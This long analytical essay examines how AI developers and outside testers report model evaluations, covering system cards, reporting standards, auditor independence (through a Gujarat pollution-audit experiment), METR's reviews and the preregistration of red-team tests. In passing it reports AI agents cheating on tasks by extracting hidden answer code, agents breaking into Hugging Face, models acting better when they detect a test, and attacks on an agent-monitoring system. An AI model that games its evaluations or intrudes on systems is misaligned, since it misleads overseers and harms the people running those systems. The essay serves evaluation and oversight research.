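In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company restricted access to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. The model's *System Card* (2026) reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic also published a handful of the software flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

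Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of the rest, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For some of the withheld flaws, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document that lets anyone confirm later that the document has not changed. Once developers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can release the report and prove that it had the report in April. Readers can also notice if Anthropic never releases a promised report.

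Anyone can check the old code to confirm that the published flaws exist, but these examples are weak evidence about the other 99% of the collection. Under worst-case bounds for the missing results, the share of serious flaws in the whole collection could be almost anything. Anthropic did report that professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That supports the ratings, but how strongly depends on how Anthropic chose the 198 reports and how many false alarms were removed beforehand.

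A claimed "leap" also implies a comparison with older models, which a list of flaws can't support. If two models each find one serious flaw per 1,000 searches, a company that runs 100,000 searches with the new model and 1,000 with the old one will find about 100 flaws with the new model and about one with the old. To compare the models, a reader needs the number of searches, their cost, the amount of human help and the results of older models on the same code. A flaw's age can't replace this information, since the flaw may have survived for decades only because few people examined that code.

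In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but considered the practical gain in finding them unclear. The most publicized examples were of the model finding flaws, where the evidence of improvement was weaker.

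The card for Mythos 5.1 reports a test on roughly 830 entry points in open-source software. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. It gained full control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a step up from both older models. The lead over Opus 5 probably isn't chance, but the lead over Mythos 5 could easily be.

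The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of the Firefox browser. In every trial, the model could choose which of the same 50 kinds of crash to develop into an exploit, so a few easy flaws could account for most of the successes. The trials also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do. The 98% success rate therefore shows great skill at this task, but it doesn't measure the model's chance of breaking into a working browser.

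### What reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Their checklist covers many of the details missing from the results above, such as the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty, and how the developer checked its graders. Under the standard, a report should also explain what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, whether the developer registered that rule beforehand, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

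In its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged the model to be below its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher results would have changed it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. In the same round of tests, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader can't tell whether 16 out of 16, or a score of 5, would have changed the decision. The participants' answers are also guesses about what they would have done without the model, and a control group without access would have provided better evidence.

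STREAM has limits that its creators acknowledge. It measures the quality of the report, not of the evaluation, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a weak evaluation. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, though McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply to red-teaming too. Its summary checklist has no item for evaluations that the developer ran but did not report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting framework, fills that gap with questions about whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and how the developer dealt with the risk of selective reporting.

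Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most capable models, signatories must send a model report to the AI Office, which supervises them. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding its large-scale risks, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored the tests. The developer still decides which results are relevant, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

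The Code requires the report to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Random selection prevents a developer from illustrating a test with its most flattering transcripts, and it lets officials see what an ordinary trial looked like and whether the scoring made sense. If the judge had scored a fifth of the responses wrongly, five samples would include at least one such error 67% of the time.

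Five samples are far too few to estimate a failure rate. If a model fails in 10% of trials, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show a failure, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after five clean samples is 45%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still only describe the trials the developer ran. If the prompts were easy, the testers unskilled or the budget small, even a random sample would only show how the model did on an undemanding test. It also can't include trials from an evaluation that the developer left out of the report. The AI Office could at least make sure the sample is random by choosing the trial numbers itself.

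### Developers' reasons for brevity

The risk of misuse can justify AI developers, like security firms, in withholding transcripts and test questions, but it seldom justifies withholding the number of tasks, testers or hours. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

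The testers' instructions are harder to report because they can be dangerous to publish but also affect the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the kind of risk named in the instructions altered the results about as much as changing the model under test. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers were trying to find. Where the exact wording is too risky to release, the paper recommends describing its main features.

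McCaslin and colleagues also note that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with contributions from several teams and outside firms. That may excuse a thin analysis but not a missing count, since whoever wrote "over 6,500 requests" presumably had the log. Lack of time is a fairer objection to Kaur's reporting template, which has 22 fields for each category of harm. A company that tests 16 policy areas, as Anthropic does, would have to complete 352 entries for every model. Kaur says that this is mostly a matter of reporting, but some fields, such as the positive control, require new experiments. A developer short of time could start by reporting what counts as a trial, the number of trials and failures, how many attempts each trial allowed, and why testing stopped.

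Developers may also want to keep the design of a safeguard confidential. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure to balance openness against confidentiality and the risk of misuse. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met the standard for transparency. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, though the pattern is plausible because admitting uncertainty is easier than publishing the record. Developers can also show where they have cut something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

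System cards are already long, and few people will read 200 pages, so developers could publish tables of counts in a separate file, as Gray Swan does with the results behind its tracker.

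## Independent testers and their ties to the companies they test

A table of counts helps readers only if they trust whoever did the counting. Companies try to earn that trust by bringing in outsiders and calling the result independent. In the 12-site example, the developer's sales staff call a security firm independent even though the developer may have chosen, briefed and paid it.

### Decisions that a company can keep for itself

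A tester's independence depends on who makes several decisions, and a developer can hand over some of them while keeping the rest. If the developer picks the testing firm, it can pick one that found little last time, so firms that want the work have a reason to become known for finding little. If the developer also pays the firm, it can make payment depend on a favourable report, or pay too little for a thorough test.

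A developer that chose testers by lottery and let a public fund pay them could still get the result it wanted by controlling the scope of the test and the testers' access. Testers who get two days with a copy of the e-mail agent that cannot send e-mail will probably find no problems. The developer could also allow a thorough test and then edit, delay or block the report. Even a firm with complete freedom may go easy on the developer because it hopes for another contract.

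A tester can be financially independent of a developer without being free to publish, or the reverse. A nonprofit funded by donations may need the developer's permission to publish, while a consultancy paid a large fee by the developer may have a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experiment on these arrangements involved factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant normally chooses and pays. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat.

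They left 240 plants under the usual system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that plants normally paid.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
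- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

At the old price of 24,000 rupees, auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported, because a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out.

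Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler) above the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59% above it. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
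|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform removed about 80% of the false passes. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still found far too many plants just within the limit.

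Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants assigned to it by lottery than at plants that had hired it. Better firms joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the result, and a tester's reputation is a poor substitute for knowing the terms on which it worked.

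The plants also cut their emissions, by 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought some of them would fail alone. For example, plants could get round a higher fee with side payments if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Two findings hint at the separate effects, though neither comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently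 rechecked became more accurate at plants under the usual system. According to J-PAL, the regulator extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015, using software that prevents auditors and officials from influencing who audits whom.

### How far the experiment carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much a tester's incentives could matter to the reader of a clean report. Under the usual system, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors hid about two in three of those violations. Under the reformed system, they hid about one in seven.

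Suppose that the skilled team in Kaur's example, which breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, hid its successes at the same rates:

| Share of successful attacks that the team hides | Likelihood ratio of one clean report |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| One in seven | 0.25 |
| Two in three | 0.72 |

A clean report from a red team that discloses every successful attack cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If an equally skilled team hides two in three of its successes, its clean report cuts those odds by little more than a quarter.

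Nobody has measured how often AI testers hide failures. Invented results are probably much rarer than they were among pollution auditors in Gujarat, and subtler distortions seem more likely. A tester who wants to keep a client may accept a narrow scope, put off the most promising attack until there is no time left to try it, or score a borderline case as a pass.

Those distortions are also harder to catch. A plant's emissions have a true concentration, which a second team can measure ten days later with the same instruments. If a second red team breaks an agent that the first team did not, it may just have been more skilled or luckier. A positive control is closer to Gujarat's rechecks, because the organisers already know what the testers should find.

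Rechecking also deters less when there are few tests. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. At the same rate, a firm that slants its reports on three red-team engagements would have a 49% chance. An overseer of AI testing would have to recheck a much larger share of engagements to deter firms as effectively.

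Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants for what the auditors found. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. A developer that volunteers for an outside test faces no comparable penalty, so it may not change anything in response to a more truthful report.

Under both systems, plants knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on those days. An auditor's independence does not protect against that, or against a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

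### What outside evaluators get to see

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways developers use outside testers. The testers may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning, test the model's robustness with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer's staff lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. In the third role, they are designing tests for the company more than checking its claims.

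A customer who reads that an outside firm "assessed" a model cannot tell which of these it did. A firm that only reviewed documents can spot a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but it will miss a bug in the test software. The Forum also leaves most of the decisions to the developer, which engages assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Its report allows the developer's own staff to do the open-ended kind of assessment if they are separate enough from the teams doing the main tests.

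The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
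| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and retrain the model on their own data | Substantial information | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine and alter the model's internal workings in full | Comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Deeper access mainly reduces false reassurance. Evaluators who can retrain a model may bring out a dangerous ability that it hides or refuses to use. Evaluators can also interpret a failure better if they know whether a separate filter caused it.

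The length of testers' access matters as much as its depth. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, had less than a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong, so they find mainly the obvious problems. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators saw.

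These levels describe what a tester could discover. A tester with AL3 access may still depend on the developer's goodwill for that access and need permission to publish.

### Who can change or stop a report

METR, the nonprofit that AISI asked to review its own incident, has been unusually open about the terms of its testing. In June 2026, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it did under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version that presumably had fewer restrictions, and the model's unedited written reasoning. This was still the shallowest kind of model access by Charnock and colleagues' definitions, because METR couldn't examine the model's internal workings.

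OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

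That candour helps, but a veto can distort the public record even if the company never uses it on a published report. Readers cannot count the reports a company blocked, or the sentences an evaluator left out because it expected an objection. They face the same problem as the customer who sees three write-ups out of 12.

Other METR projects have had looser terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. This is an improvement, although a company could still approve evidence that supports a favourable conclusion and withhold evidence that supports criticism.

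METR faced the same risk when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, apart from redactions noted in the post, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers who cannot see the redactions then at least have the evaluator's word about them as well as the company's.

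The investigation was limited more by its scope, since the investigators concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* lists what was outside that scope, including earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's response. The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Even if a report on one week is accurate, its readers may be unable to tell whether that week was typical.

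There is little evidence on whether companies stop working with evaluators that criticise them, but what exists is encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report arguing that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Updates* show that it then evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, including the successor to the section it had criticised.

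This example involves only one company and one evaluator. METR may also find it easier than most evaluators to risk displeasing a client, because it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to its August announcement. A security firm that depends on fees would lose more by displeasing a client.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and did not say what the researchers had shared.

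Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

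The accounts conflict about motive, but both could be right about the events. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still tell it something that company policy forbids sharing. An outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to judge whether that happened.

Whichever account is right, the case matters to readers of outside evaluations because investigators who spend six days inside a company depend on its employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, METR and others may learn less from the remaining staff, and published reports would not show it. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what its employees may tell the evaluator and who decides unclear cases.

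METR continued to publish work on OpenAI after the dispute. Two weeks later, it announced the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### Proposals and rules

Some testers examine companies' models without being invited. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues urged AI companies to treat outside researchers more as software companies treat people who report security flaws. They called for standard flaw reports and rules of engagement, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to share reports with every company affected, since the same flaw often affects several companies' models.

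A disclosure programme would largely fix the selection problem, because researchers would volunteer instead of being chosen by the company, and it would make publishing less risky for them. It could show that particular flaws exist, but it would not produce failure rates. People seldom report tests that find nothing, so the total number of tests is unknown.

METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out those investigations, or at least review them. A complete log would prevent a company from choosing which incidents are recorded, but the company could still choose the investigators unless someone else appoints them.

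*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes that auditors use deep and secure access to non-public information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. It sets out four assurance levels for these audits, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. The levels would show readers how much an auditor could verify. They mostly address access and competence, and a company could in principle hire a friendly auditor at any level.

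Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that makes it the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits start in 2028, a developer will be unable to skip a year in which it expects bad news. But audits in Gujarat had been compulsory since 1996, and the auditors still hid most violations as long as the plants hired them. How well the Illinois audits work will depend heavily on who appoints the auditor and how much of the report the public can read.

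Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will choose and pay the auditors and decide whether to renew their contracts. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time will begin work before those standards exist. At first, the commitment can add competence and an outside view, but little independence.

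A regulator that wanted to copy the Gujarat audit experiment could collect a fee from every large developer, choose the tester at random from a list of qualified firms, and secretly include a system with a planted fault among those to be tested. The contract could also give the tester the right to publish its counts and conclusions by a fixed date, after removing details that would help an attacker. None of these measures is unusual, and together they would remove most of the developer's opportunities to influence the result.

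### Objections to outside testing

Developers can fairly object that outsiders know less about a system than the people who built it. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge the model's abilities. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to noze, the evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. To read every transcript in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day. The investigators relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models to do the reading.

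This is a good reason to give outsiders more time and information and to keep the company's internal tests, but not to rely on internal tests alone. An easy partial remedy is for the developer to state whether its own results contradict the outsider's, as Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once did for METR. Readers would still depend on the developer's word, but a false statement would be a specific lie that someone could later expose.

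Leaks are a more serious concern. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can sometimes work out details of the model's design. Notes on how to defeat a safeguard would be valuable to attackers. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and on-site rooms where evaluators read documents they can't take away.

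Evaluators also have to protect themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted to a small group inside the organisation. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Irregular's misconfigured environments show that an outside tester can also do damage without leaking anything. These risks justify security requirements for testers and limits on who sees what, but not a developer veto over conclusions, because a reviewer can remove a trade secret and keep the finding.

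Few organisations can do this testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls the field nascent and lists sustainable funding and rules for sharing findings among its unsolved problems. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough to assign them by lottery. If only two firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a lottery would still stop the developer from choosing between them, but the selected firm may not have staff available.

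Scarcity also makes each client more important. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client would cut a fully booked team's work by about 7%. A testing firm with four AI developers as equal clients would lose a quarter. Central funding would help even before there are enough firms for random assignment, because a tester's income would no longer depend on keeping each developer happy.

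A perfectly independent tester can still be unskilled or run too few tests. If a team hides nothing but breaks only 30% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.78. That is slightly weaker evidence of safety than a clean report from the skilled team that hides two of every three successes. Three clean engagements are also just as small a sample when the tester is independent.

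METR's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how little certainty a capable and candid tester may be able to offer. It estimated the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

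| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. A tester that needed to please its client could have published only the one that suited the client best, and readers would have had no reason to suspect the others existed.

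## Registering red-team tests in advance and reporting all of them

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it already had a usual rule for scoring cheating, so readers could see which of its three estimates it would normally have reported. Most testers give readers no such check, but they could do so by preregistering, which means filing a dated test plan and decision rule before the results are known. If the security firm in the 12-site example had registered all 12 engagements, it could still have published results from only three, but customers would have known that nine were missing.

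### Registries and registered reports

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes the usual procedure in psychology. Researchers upload a document with their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis to a public repository such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which records the date. They can keep the document hidden until they publish, then link to it so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. They may depart from the plan if they say so and explain why.

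A registry collects such entries for a whole field. The US registry of medical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and holds more than half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Anyone can search the registry for studies whose results never appeared, though an entry does not show that a study is good.

A registered report adds a promise to publish. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve it, the journal guarantees to publish the final paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's permission. *Cortex*, a neuroscience journal, launched the format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that over 300 journals now offer it.

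A regulator, an industry body or a trade publication could take the journal's role for a red-team test. Its reviewers could also catch a weak design in time to change it. They might have told the firm, for example, that three sites would be too few to support the word "secure".

### What changed when other fields registered their studies

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

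Registration required researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, about the same share as before 2000. A red team that tests an agent for leaks, fraud and deleted files could likewise lead its report with whichever result suits the client.

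But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes at the same time. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. Kaplan and Irvin found that the trials used placebos at about the same rate in both periods, which rules out a change in placebo use as the explanation, but they do not claim that registration caused the drop.

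In Kaplan and Irvin's table, 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000. Many of them probably registered after patients had enrolled, so their researchers committed themselves before publication but not necessarily before the trial began.

Registered reports show a similar gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The ordinary papers were a random sample from a search of 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". However, researchers chose the format themselves, and may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, since the journal will publish the paper even if the idea fails.

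*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) made a closer comparison and found almost no difference. It matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, though the 99% confidence interval for the preregistered figure is wide, from about 55% to 79%. Preregistration did go with better planning. More of the preregistered studies included a calculation of the sample size needed (55% against 23%), and their median sample was larger (216 people against 116).

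All 386 of those studies had been published, so the comparison cannot show how many preregistered studies researchers abandoned because the results were disappointing. That may explain much of the contrast with Scheel and colleagues' findings. Preregistration makes it harder to change the analysis, but only a commitment to publish prevents researchers from withholding an unwelcome result. Van den Akker and colleagues also counted every hypothesis in a paper, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first, which is probably the one researchers most want to confirm. Nobody randomly assigned these studies to a format, so the relative importance of preregistration and the commitment to publish is uncertain. For red teaming, it would be unwise to register a test plan without also committing to publish the results.

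### Registered trials that never report

When the promise to register and report is weak, many studies go unregistered or unreported, as has happened with medical trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance and had posted results in the registry for 46%. Within five years, they had reported results for 81% in the registry, a journal article or a conference abstract.

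Registries can contain very few results when no law requires them. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, 1,464 trials run by 30 British universities (89.6% of those due) had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov and were not legally required to post them there. Some of those results may have appeared in journals. Among US trials that are legally required to report, 29.6% have no results, according to Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). The two groups of trials differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a legal duty helps a good deal but still leaves many results missing.

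In March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. It could identify these trials only because they were in a registry. Nobody could send a similar letter to AI developers or security firms, because outsiders don't know which tests these companies have run.

### Proposals for AI tests

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said it uses the practice in its own work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at AISI, criticises studies of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, and warns against relying on striking anecdotes without clear hypotheses. A transcript in which a model appears to plot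 against its users may support the claim that such behaviour exists, but it supports little more if the researchers never said what result would have counted against their theory.

*PREP-Eval* is the most detailed proposal for AI evaluations in general. It divides an evaluation into six phases and puts registration at the end of the third, after the evaluators have settled their goals, design and project plan. They can register publicly or file privately with a review board or other trusted body. At the end of the sixth phase, they file a report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues want red teams to estimate the probability and impact of failures instead of finding as many as possible, which would make the results more useful for claims about failure rates. They accept that the protocol does not suit purely exploratory work or tests on very short timelines. The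 problem with short timelines is serious for AI, because outside evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a model before its release. A developer could address it by registering a standing protocol once and adding only the version and dates for each new model.

Vaccaro's proposal concerns experiments that treat AI agents like participants in a psychology study, but most of it applies to red teaming. Researchers would register the exact model version, settings and prompts, the number of retries, and how they will treat refused or garbled responses. They would also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried before choosing the final design. Small choices can determine the result. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and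 other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have reported three models that all showed human-like anchoring, and readers would have thought the finding was robust.

John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration necessary, because a researcher can run hundreds of versions and report one. Both arguments apply to automated tests. A firm would struggle to repeat a human red-team engagement that costs tens of thousands of dollars until it got a favorable result, but it can still choose which engagements to publish.

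Kaur, whose likelihood ratios the earlier calculations use, proposes four reforms. One is for developers to preregister the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. The others are to report what a result supports instead of the raw observation, to let independent bodies keep unpublished test sets, and to have independent evaluators judge whether a test could support the claim. The evaluators could make that judgment before the test, as in a registered report.

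Gringras's own preregistered study of scaffolds departed from its plan in several ways. The questions registered to measure sycophancy turned out not to measure it, because they asked about facts such as how AI models work. Gringras added new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a non-safety comparison. Gringras also tested six models instead of five, changed the main statistical method and, through a configuration error, gave the scaffolded models half the registered output length. A follow-up experiment reused questions from the main study instead of using new ones as planned, and Gringras did not run the statistical tests registered for it.

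Readers know about all of these changes because the paper compares them with the original plan. They can, for instance, put less weight on the sycophancy results, which rest on questions chosen after data collection began. Registration also made it harder to hide wrong predictions. The data confirmed one of the four registered predictions about particular question sets. But registration did not stop Gringras from registering the wrong questions, a mistake an outside reviewer might have noticed.

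### A registration for the 12-site test

Suppose that the developer of the e-mail agent has 400 customers and wants to know whether it may advertise the agent as having passed a security test. The security firm could register the following plan:

| Field | Registered entry | Before testing ends |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible sites | All 400 customers using the agent on 1 March | Number public, names sealed |
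| How the firm draws them | A public lottery held after registration puts customers in order; the firm approaches them in that order until 12 agree | Public |
| System | Exact versions of the model and agent, with each customer's usual settings | Versions public, customers' settings sealed |
| Trial | One whole engagement at one site | Public |
| Testers | Four, each taking three or four sites, with no conferring | Number and experience public, names sealed |
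| Budget | 40 hours per site | Public |
| Success rule | The agent sends a planted record outside the customer's company; two people check the logs | Rule public, record sealed |
| Stopping rule | At each site, the first success or 40 hours; 12 sites in all, whatever the early results | Public |
| Positive control | Two copies with a planted flaw, mixed in with the real sites | Number public, flaw and location sealed |
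| Attack plans | The testers' initial ideas | Sealed |
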